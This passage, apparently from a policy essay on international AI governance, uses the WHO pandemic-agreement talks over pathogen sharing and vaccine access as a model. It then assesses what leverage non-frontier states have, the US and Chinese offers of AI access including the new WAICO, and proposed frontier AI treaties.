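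The refusal was effective because flu viruses mutate, so other governments needed a steady supply of new samples. Old ones cannot show whether a virus has begun to spread easily between people, and a vaccine matched to last year's strain may fail against this year's. Critics said Indonesia was endangering everyone, above all Indonesians, who would have been among the first to die if the virus had begun spreading unnoticed.

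WHO members took four years to negotiate a response, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. It is not a treaty, but a company that wants viruses from the network has to sign a binding contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. The list includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing manufacturers in developing countries.

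No flu pandemic has occurred since then, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver or whether their home governments would let the doses out of the country. The framework also has two gaps that mattered when COVID-19 arrived. It covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its contracts apply to physical samples but not to genetic sequences.

### The queue for COVID-19 vaccines

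Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Within days the American company Moderna had used it to design a vaccine, without needing a sample, and no contract with WHO obliged Moderna to share doses. Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues point out in *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty* that high-income countries secured far more vaccine than they needed and left many low-income countries unable to vaccinate their people.

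COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines jointly, planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Its main supplier was an Indian factory, and India stopped most vaccine exports in March as its own cases surged. At the end of the year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for its first AstraZeneca vaccine, more than twice the European Union's price.

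Sharing information could also harm the countries that did it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana quickly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many rich countries banned flights from the region.

An opinion article, The Brussels Times' *Will Europe block the pandemic agreement because of one word*, cites an estimate in Nature that vaccine hoarding caused more than one million deaths. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how fast poorer countries could have vaccinated people, but richer countries undoubtedly got vaccines first. Scientists had previously shared samples and data fairly openly. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic agreement's unfinished chapter* attributes many countries' new caution to their memory of waiting for vaccines. In terms of the joining rule, these countries' estimate of p for a voluntary promise of vaccines had fallen, and they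 wanted something they could enforce.

### Technology transfer "as mutually agreed"

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Technology transfer had been the last obstacle in April, as Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement* reported. Developing countries wanted the know-how to make their own vaccines, and European governments with large drug industries wanted the text to describe any transfer as voluntary.

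The compromise is in Article 11 of the text WHO (2025) adopted, which requires each member to promote or encourage technology transfer "as mutually agreed". A footnote defines this phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". "Willingly undertaken" is hard to distinguish from "voluntary". Health Action International's *Pandemic agreement the final hurdle* describes the wording as a further retreat into voluntary measures, after negotiators had dropped limits on patent enforcement during pandemics.

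The same footnote leaves members' rights under other agreements intact. Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* notes that governments can therefore still use compulsory measures if voluntary talks fail. The main measure is a compulsory licence, which lets a local factory make a patented product without the owner's consent. Such licences help most with simple pills. A complicated vaccine also requires skills and process details that the patent does not contain, and a government cannot order engineers in another country to teach them.

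Article 9 may do more in the long run. It obliges members to adopt policies on including access terms, such as licences for manufacturers in developing countries, in publicly funded research grants. A company is more likely to accept such terms before it has a product to protect. However, each government decides how strict its policy will be.

### A fifth of production

Developing states did better in Article 12, which sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Countries share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO then distributes the products according to risk and need, with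 particular attention to developing countries.

Manufacturers produced about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX delivered, and at least half of them would have been free. The words "real time" in the article matter as much as the percentage, because they entitle WHO to part of each month's output while rich countries are still vaccinating their own people.

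WHO members have not yet defined a "participating manufacturer". If the companies that sign make only half of the world's doses, WHO's share falls to 10% of the total. A contract between WHO and a company also does not bind the country where the factory is. Members only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, so a government could still restrict vaccine exports, as India did in March 2021. An AI company's promise to provide computing power abroad would have the same weakness if its home government could block the export.

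### Who has to sign a contract

Members left the details of the exchange to an annex. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers will sign binding contracts with WHO, but the article does not specify whether governments must make companies participate. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, objected in its February 2026 *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the latest draft bound countries to share pathogens rapidly but did not oblige any government to require or enforce contracts.

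Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that by September almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round wanted standard contracts. The EU opposed them, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had criticised the developing countries' approach as "transactional". Indonesia, speaking for an alliance called the Group for Equity, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

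The drug industry has accepted the central exchange. In March 2026 IFPMA, the international federation of research-based drug companies, urged negotiators to preserve the agreed set-aside of products (*Statement 23 March 2026*, 2026). It objects to other terms that might be attached. Its conditions in November 2025 included a narrow list of pathogens and flexibility for companies with different capacities and technologies (IFPMA, 2025). In December 2025 it argued that fast, open access to pathogens and data had worked during COVID-19 but fair distribution had not, and that negotiators should fix distribution without damaging access. It also asked for legal certainty and no duplicated obligations (IFPMA, 2025).

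There is a sound economic argument against placing rigid obligations on companies that use pathogen samples. A company decides whether to study a virus long before it knows whether a product will result. If using a sample creates duties that attach to any later product, the company may choose another virus, especially since most outbreak diseases offer little profit. High-income governments also fear that rigid obligations would discourage investment and scientific collaboration, according to Morich (2026), in *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*. These governments are protecting their own industries, since most of the research happens in their countries, but African countries also get no benefit if a vaccine is never developed.

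Experience with flu partly answers the argument, because several of the largest flu vaccine makers signed contracts under the 2011 framework and stayed in the business. But flu vaccine has a reliable market every winter, unlike a vaccine for a rare haemorrhagic fever. Lighter terms for early research, with full obligations once a company sells a product, would meet much of the industry's concern.

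### Anonymous access to sequences

A contract is useful only if WHO knows who has to sign it. Some databases, such as GenBank in the United States, let anyone download a sequence without registering. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to keep anonymous access, which would make benefit sharing impossible to enforce. Their strongest reason is that getting permissions would slow scientists down during an outbreak, when thousands of them compare sequences from many countries.

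*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two rival designs that negotiators received in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, pathogen data would stay on national or regional computers, and only the results of an analysis would leave them. Users would register once, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. In response to worries about delay, the African countries cite a European genomic network that they say responds in about 5 to 30 minutes. It is less clear how the model would work for a vaccine designer who needs the sequence itself, since a virus's sequence is short enough to email.

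The EU's "hybrid" model would let the country providing the data choose between open and restricted routes under common rules. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026) says that no country would have to share openly. Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, objects that the open route would have no benefit-sharing conditions.

Scientists already differ on whether to restrict the use of the pathogen sequences they share. When Ebola and hantavirus broke out in 2026, researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo published their Ebola sequences with restrictions on use, while researchers based in Switzerland released hantavirus sequences without any, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. IFPMA warned in its *Statement 6 July 2026* that the shift away from open access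 could undermine the scientific response to outbreaks.

Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on medicines and patents, would avoid the database problem by separating access to vaccines from the sharing of samples. Governments would require any company to show that it had a binding access agreement with WHO before it could sell pandemic products, regardless of where it got the sequence. This would cover companies that download sequences anonymously. But drug companies depend most on sales in rich countries, so developing states would exchange leverage they control for a rule that mostly American and European regulators would have to enforce.

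In November, Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, argued that the exchange system is needed even when sequences are available elsewhere. It said countries will share quickly when they can trace how others use their data and see what they get in return (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is probably true of future samples, but it does not give countries back their leverage over a sequence that somebody has already published.

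### Outbreaks that never become pandemics

The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. WHO also declares public health emergencies of international concern, a lower level of alarm. It declared eight between 2009 and 2024, and only two of them, swine flu and COVID-19, were pandemics. A Central African country could share Ebola samples for decades without qualifying for the 20%. Article 12 also requires some benefits in these lesser emergencies but does not specify an amount.

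Developing countries therefore want benefits to start earlier. *WHO*, a report by Ramakrishnan (2026) for Third World Network, describes developed countries that wanted access to pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies but would not commit to sharing products during them. One developing-country delegate told the group that without contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". Other delegations, from both rich and poor countries, suggested starting with a short list of pathogens, which would reduce the duties on both sides.

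Developed countries also want health ministries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The EU worries that a government might otherwise not report a discovery because nobody was ill yet. Opponents reply that scientists sometimes find new viruses in animals in remote areas that pose no immediate threat to people, and that governments should assess the risk before reporting. A false alarm can lead to travel bans, which southern African countries have experienced, so the country that reports early bears most of the harm.

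By mid-2026 the EU had accepted, at least partly, that some structured sharing should apply in emergencies short of a pandemic. Health Policy Watch describes this as a possible basis for compromise. Negotiators had made less progress on money. Some countries want companies to pay only for running the system, and others want payments linked to sales.

### No annex, no signatures

The annex talks began in July 2025. By August, around 100 countries had put forward their views in 17 proposals, and the first draft grew from seven pages to 37 as delegations put back wording they wanted. Negotiators missed their deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and members gave themselves up to another year. South Africa's delegate argued that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The decision to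 extend the talks gave developing countries a mandate to develop legally binding contracts but did not settle the contracts' content.

Further rounds followed in July, September and November. The November round ended on the 13th without a finished text, though its chairs reported significant progress. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March 2027 and now aim to finish by May, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, estimated in May 2026 that the agreement could be two to three years from taking effect.

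Article 31 bars states from signing the agreement until members adopt the annex, a condition Morich calls uncommon in international law. Article 12 adds that all parts of the exchange must start at the same time. In 2025 negotiators had saved the treaty by postponing the hardest question, the terms of the exchange. Such a delay would normally favour the states that wanted the general duties, because they could collect signatures while leaving the exchange vague, as the nuclear treaty's sponsors did with peaceful technology. Here the general duties must wait for the annex too. Developing countries will therefore know the terms before they sign, whereas members of the weapons treaties often learned only afterwards what suppliers would refuse to sell.

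This arrangement gives them leverage because rich governments want the treaty too. In March 2026 the EU's *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) warned that without the annex, the world would be less able to prevent and respond to pandemics. The contracts also ease the commitment problem, because a company would have to bind itself before it got the pathogen.

Because of the delay, if a pandemic started tomorrow, WHO would have no claim to 20% of any pandemic products. Its members have only urged one another to act voluntarily. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French co-chair, warned before taking up the post that experienced negotiators leave when talks drag on.

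The United States, which has withdrawn from WHO, has meanwhile been negotiating the same access country by country, offering health aid in return for samples and outbreak data. Morich counted 15 such deals in January 2026, and there were nearly three dozen by late April. Such a deal can make sense for a health ministry that needs money this year, but it raises N, the value of staying outside the multilateral treaty, and leaves the remaining countries with less to bargain over.

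### What non-frontier states could withhold over AI

Pathogen samples give their holders leverage because other states fear going without them, cannot easily get them elsewhere and keep needing new ones. Genetic sequences give less leverage because one published copy is enough for everyone. Most of what non-frontier states could withhold over AI would give them less leverage than a fresh virus sample does.

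| Asset | Best-placed states | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Data | States whose languages AI companies lack data for | Weak |
| Minerals | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia, Chile | Weak against chipmakers, stronger against battery makers |
| Energy | Gulf monarchies, a few states with spare hydropower | Strong for a few, while companies are short of power |
| Sites and access for inspectors | Any state that could hide or host chips | Strong if many states act together |
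| Votes | All states | Moderate, and only in a forum that needs them |
| Markets | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Strong for India, weak for a small state alone |

Data resembles a pathogen's genetic sequence in that a company can copy it once and keep it. A company also needs recordings of Yoruba speech, for example, mainly to serve Yoruba speakers, not to build a more capable model. A country could charge for new recordings, but it could hardly delay a frontier training run by refusing to supply them.

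Minerals are harder to copy. Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and when it restricted exports in 2025, the price more than doubled. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies built smelters there to keep their supply, which is an encouraging precedent for trading a resource for industry. But batteries and steel use far more of these metals than chips do, so a ban aimed at AI would mostly hurt other buyers. It might also strengthen China, one of the treaty's sponsors, because China refines much of the ore.

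Electricity is a tighter constraint on AI companies in 2026, which strengthens the bargaining position of states that can supply a large site quickly. A strict treaty would weaken that position. If its sponsors halted the training of larger models, as Scher and colleagues propose, companies would need fewer new power stations and less metal. A state that relies on its energy for leverage should therefore settle its terms before the limits take effect.

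A treaty would raise the value of access for inspectors, because its sponsors would have to keep checking other countries for hidden chips, year after year. Access to territory is thus the closest equivalent to a virus sample. One poor state with no data centres could refuse access with little effect, but if fifty states refused together, the sponsors would have to rely on spies and satellites over a large area. Refusing inspectors would also be less dangerous to those states than withholding a virus, at least until somebody used the uninspected area to train a dangerous model.

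Market access has the advantage that a government can bargain with it regardless of what companies have already copied. India could require a frontier company to provide computing power or local testing as a condition of sale, and the company would probably negotiate. If Barbados made the same demand, it might lose the service. Even India would deprive its own citizens and businesses if it blocked a service, and it could not easily stop people from downloading open-weight models.

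How much a state's vote counts would depend on rules that the treaty's sponsors largely write. If the sponsors negotiated in a small group and required only a few ratifications, a General Assembly majority would affect the treaty's legitimacy but not whether it took effect. If they wanted a universal treaty, large blocs could bargain as they have over pandemics. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalled that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the pandemic talks while African countries had one or two each, so 47 African countries pooled their knowledge and took a common position.

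Separate deals can undermine pooling, as Washington's health agreements show. Sponsors of an AI treaty would have even more to offer individual members of a bloc, since a few thousand chips could transform one country's research programme. Non-frontier states could protect themselves by copying Article 12 and insisting that chip registers and inspections begin on the same day as the promised access. Sponsors who thought frontier AI could become catastrophic within a year or two would find it hard to wait. They might concede quickly, or start without the holdouts and enforce the limits through the chip supply.

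## American and Chinese offers of AI access, and why states doubt them

The United States and China already compete to supply AI to non-frontier states, and neither asks them to limit their own AI development in return. A state can take these offers without joining a frontier AI treaty, so they raise N, the value of staying out. The offers are also the best evidence governments have for estimating p, the chance that the two most likely sponsors of a treaty would keep a promise of access.

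### American chips, by rank and then by negotiation

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Australia, would be able to buy almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes would be able to buy effectively none. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland, would each face a ceiling of roughly 50,000 leading chips in total from 2025 through 2027. A government could double its country's ceiling by aligning its export controls with those of the United States.

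Most poor countries would never have reached the US rule's ceiling on chips. For comparison, the UN's proposed $3 billion fund would be enough to buy about 740 chips for each developing country. The rule would have constrained countries planning large data centres, but all the others could still see from it how far Washington trusted them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated access country by country. In 2026 it relaxed chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates following that country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The change looks like a reward for that support. Governments now have to guess what Washington will want next, whereas under the tiers they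 knew their limits and how to raise them.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, in which a group of American companies offers chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications in one bid. Federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees. One stated purpose is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The customer still pays, and a country that buys every layer from American companies gives the US government several ways to interrupt its service.

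American companies have begun to hold back their strongest models too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The reason for the delay was serious. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. The gain in finding flaws was less clear, so the organisations that had to wait may have lost little. But a private company decided who went first, and a ministry in Accra or Dhaka had no right to early access.

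### China's free models and its draft controls

China's main offer is open-weight models. Chinese companies make the best ones, though they trail the strongest American models by some months. At the UN dialogue in July, Beijing presented open-weight models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

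A free model still needs expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 18 of them just to load the model, at a cost of more than $500,000. Eighteen chips would exceed the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a ministry that ran the model on its own machines would have to register them and admit inspectors.

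China also offers training. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East instead reported 5,000 research projects, as part of a five-year support programme. If the pledge is for training places spread over five years, 130 developing countries would each get about eight a year.

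Chips are the weak part of China's offer. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Chinese manufacturers probably have few chips to spare for customers abroad, so a country that wants a very large data centre still mostly needs American permission. This may change. Huawei showed a new system for training large models at the Shanghai conference, and InfoCom reported that Nvidia thinks its exclusion from China has helped competitors build larger networks of customers and developers.

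In the same speech, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI. Three months later, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft has wide exemptions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It excludes technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. It covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese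 AI* (2026).

A government that has already downloaded a Chinese model loses nothing under this draft. But it has less reason to count on getting the next one, because officials can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. The draft also puts the fewest restrictions on online access, which a Chinese company could cut off within hours.

### What a supplier can take back

Forms of access differ in how easily the supplier can end them.

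| Form of access | Can the supplier end it? | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on order | Yes, if its government refuses a licence | The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022 |
| Chips already installed | Not easily, though repairs and software updates can stop | No known shutdown from abroad |
| Foreign cloud services | Yes, at once | Microsoft suspended an Indian refiner's services in 2025 |
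| Models used online | Yes, at once | OpenAI blocked its programming interface in China in 2024 |
| Downloaded open-weight models | No, though new versions can stop | China's draft controls could slow future releases |
| Training | No | Graduates keep what they have learned |

Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, lost its email and other Microsoft services in July 2025 after the European Union put it under sanctions. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows how a dispute between other governments can disrupt an Indian company's computer services. These were ordinary office tools, but many companies buy AI from the same few cloud providers.

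Anthropic went further than OpenAI in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they were based. These cut-offs affected a strategic rival and a company under sanctions. No ordinary developing country seems to have lost its AI access for political reasons, and China does not seem to have cut any country off from a model. But China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States, and required licences for buyers everywhere. Governments therefore know that both powers will restrict supplies they control for political ends, even if neither has yet done this to a poor country with AI.

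Open-weight models are the most dependable access on offer because no supplier can recall them. For the same reason, a strict AI treaty would have to stop companies from releasing the most dangerous ones. Companies could still release open-weight models below the treaty's limit, but above it developing states would have to rely on online access that a sponsor could end.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

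China has also built an institution around its offer. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

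The members' own accounts are a little more specific. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's aims. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software. According to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, Kazakhstan's government told its citizens that the organisation would help close the technology gap between countries. The government also said it would develop common approaches to safe AI "exclusively for civilian purposes", a remit that would exclude checks on military laboratories.

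None of these accounts mentions a quantity of chips, a fund, a limit on training or a right to inspect. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South. Judging by these descriptions, the promise of access is about as firm as the one in Article IV of the nuclear treaty.

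Much will depend on the voting rules and on who pays. China hosts the headquarters and is the depositary, the government that keeps the formal documents of acceptance. If China also pays most of the budget, an equal vote will not protect members from a change of policy in Beijing, just as equal seats on the Green Climate Fund's board did not protect that fund from a change of policy in Washington.

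RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa among the first signatories. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. Shortly before the ceremony, Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* had put the number of participating states at up to 50.

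The membership closely matches the tiers of the 2025 chip rule, which Washington has abandoned. None of the 37 founders on those two lists was among the 18 allies in the top tier. At least ten were in the bottom tier, including Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Myanmar. Those ten had little American access to lose by joining, and China was the only large supplier open to them. Most of the rest, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Vietnam, were in the middle tier and can deal with both powers, so their signatures are better evidence that the Chinese offer attracts governments with a choice.

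Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have signed. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had been "making inroads" in the region through capacity building, and that it "portrays itself" as the voice of countries left behind in AI. The words "portrays itself" suggest that the diplomat had some doubts.

Some founders joined to get help, but Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Developing states may find that several members joined to sell to them.

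China ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after signing it, according to *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (Beijing Daily, 2026). It was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but the Russian decree took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia. Three days after China's ratification, Guo was still speaking of preparations to set up the organisation.

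In the joining rule, WAICO offers a modest A for a C close to zero. A government does not need much trust in China to accept such terms, so the 38 signatures are weak evidence of how many states would believe a Chinese promise made in exchange for inspections. WAICO could still affect a treaty by giving its members another source of models and training if China stayed outside. If China became a sponsor, it could deliver its share of the promised access through WAICO, which developing states had already joined.

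### Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa endorse both

Three of WAICO's founders (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) were also among the first 20 states to endorse the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Finnish-Norwegian statement on AI safety. These three may be hedging, which means staying on good terms with rival suppliers so that neither can do too much harm by withdrawing. India did not join WAICO or endorse the Call.

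But a government's endorsement of both texts is weak evidence that it is hedging between Washington and Beijing. The United States had not endorsed the Call. The texts also deal with different subjects, so a government that wants both safeguards and technology could sincerely sign both. It would be better evidence if a government accepted offers from both powers and said it wanted to avoid depending on either.

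Kazakhstan meets the first half of that test. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed an AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and in September Kazakhstan endorsed the Call.

Madiyev's explanation stresses ambition more than insurance. He said that states now compete for talent, computing power, data and a part in writing the international rules, according to Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. Kazakhstan is planning a data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt, which could power more than half a million H100s, so it has a strong reason to stay acceptable to Washington, which controls the best chips. It also has long borders with China and Russia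 and does not want to offend them. Kazakhstan would probably have kept a lower profile if it had wanted only insurance, but President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*.

Brazil, which was not on the Call's first list, gives reasons that sound more like hedging. According to Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026), the government argues that the country must not depend on any model, Chinese or Western, and says it talks to every initiative that could bring digital sovereignty. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* also describes the signature as a hedge, and notes that Brazil is preparing an AI law similar to the European Union's.

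Hedging has limits if a country owns little AI infrastructure. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist, told Agência Brasil that if his university received 10 million reais for AI projects, it would have to spend half on cloud contracts with companies such as Amazon or Huawei. Having two suppliers helps Brazil bargain over price, but it would still be renting the infrastructure. Silveira thinks Brazil needs its own before it can absorb much from cooperation with China.

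A simpler explanation for Kenya and South Africa is that both governments seem to want safeguards as well as access, and nobody has yet made them choose between the two. Kenya signed the Seoul statement, and South Africa proposed a BRICS evaluation body.

India is more selective. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, issued a separate declaration on AI. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine of the ten member states, omitting India. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, critical minerals and energy. India's long rivalry with China is enough to explain these choices, but not why India didn't endorse the Call, since China had not endorsed it either. India may prefer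 texts that it helped to write, like the declaration from its own summit in February, and it is large enough to bargain alone.

### Whom the public trusts

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Each figure is the middle value of the national results, so Sweden counts for as much as India.

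People often trusted their own government more. The median was 55%, but the figure was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 22% in Greece. If the Indian government gave American or Chinese inspectors a say over its data centres, it would be transferring power from an institution most Indians trust to ones they may not.

Pew's sample suits this subject poorly because it included nine middle-income countries, no low-income ones, and only four of WAICO's founders: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. The Alliance of Democracies' *Democracy Perception Index 2025* covered more than 111,000 people in 100 countries that spring, and asked for general views of the great powers. China had a net rating of +14, up from +5 a year earlier, while America's had fallen from +22 to −5. The two polls ranked the United States and China in opposite orders. Some of that difference must come from the questions,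 because a person can like a country without wanting it to regulate AI. Some may also come from the index's wider sample.

Neither poll asked whether people expect a power to deliver what it promises, which is what a treaty negotiator would need to know. The European Union came first in Pew's results, and its intentions may be good, but p also depends on having something to deliver. The EU has no leading frontier AI company and few chips to give away. Governments know things the public doesn't, such as the terms of a cloud contract or a private warning from an ambassador. Many of WAICO's founders also face no competitive elections. Opinion probably matters most at ratification, when a parliament may have to justify foreign inspectors to voters.

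### If the two powers agree

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to TNW, the two countries were preparing in July 2026 for their first official AI talks under Trump. The Straits Times reported that senior leaders met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, and that Trump and Xi were due to meet four days later, with AI expected on the agenda.

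Other countries have good reason to want these talks to succeed. If frontier AI is as dangerous as many of its developers believe, a limit that binds the United States and China would protect everyone, and no other pair of governments could provide it. A narrow deal, such as an agreement between the two to warn each other about accidents, might also place no burden on other countries, because it would not require inspections there.

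The worry is that Washington and Beijing could privately settle the terms of a deal that needs other countries' compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the core of the nuclear treaty. António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has called for AI governance in which every state has a seat.

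China would also have to justify a treaty to its partners, because in September 2025 it joined the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in declaring that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. A treaty that stopped Pakistan or Uzbekistan from training a large model would be hard to reconcile with that declaration, unless China argued that the right covered only safe uses, as the nuclear powers did about reactors. The United States has rejected international control of AI altogether, so it would have to reverse its position too. An early joint treaty is therefore unlikely, though fear could change both countries' positions.

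A joint treaty would also end the competition that hedging relies on. Without a rival's offer, N would fall, and a state would need much less trust to sign. But its estimate of p might also fall. Today a government that Washington disappoints can turn to Beijing, which gives Washington some reason to keep its word. Once both powers had signed the same treaty, neither would risk losing a customer to the other.

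## What proposed frontier AI treaties offer non-frontier states

Most of the frontier AI treaties that researchers have proposed would require recipients to limit their own AI development, which the current American and Chinese offers do not. A government can compare these proposals by what it would give up, what it would get, how much say it would have and what would happen if it refused. Most describe the duties and penalties in far more detail than the benefits.

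### The proposals compared

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the main reward for joining is permission to own large numbers of AI chips. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to everyone else. Members would still have to pay for the chips, and the United States and China could cap annual world production. A member could buy chip-making machines only if both powers agreed. It would get no right to use another country's models, and the draft has no article on technical help comparable to Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each member would also have to register its chips, admit inspectors and ban some AI research.

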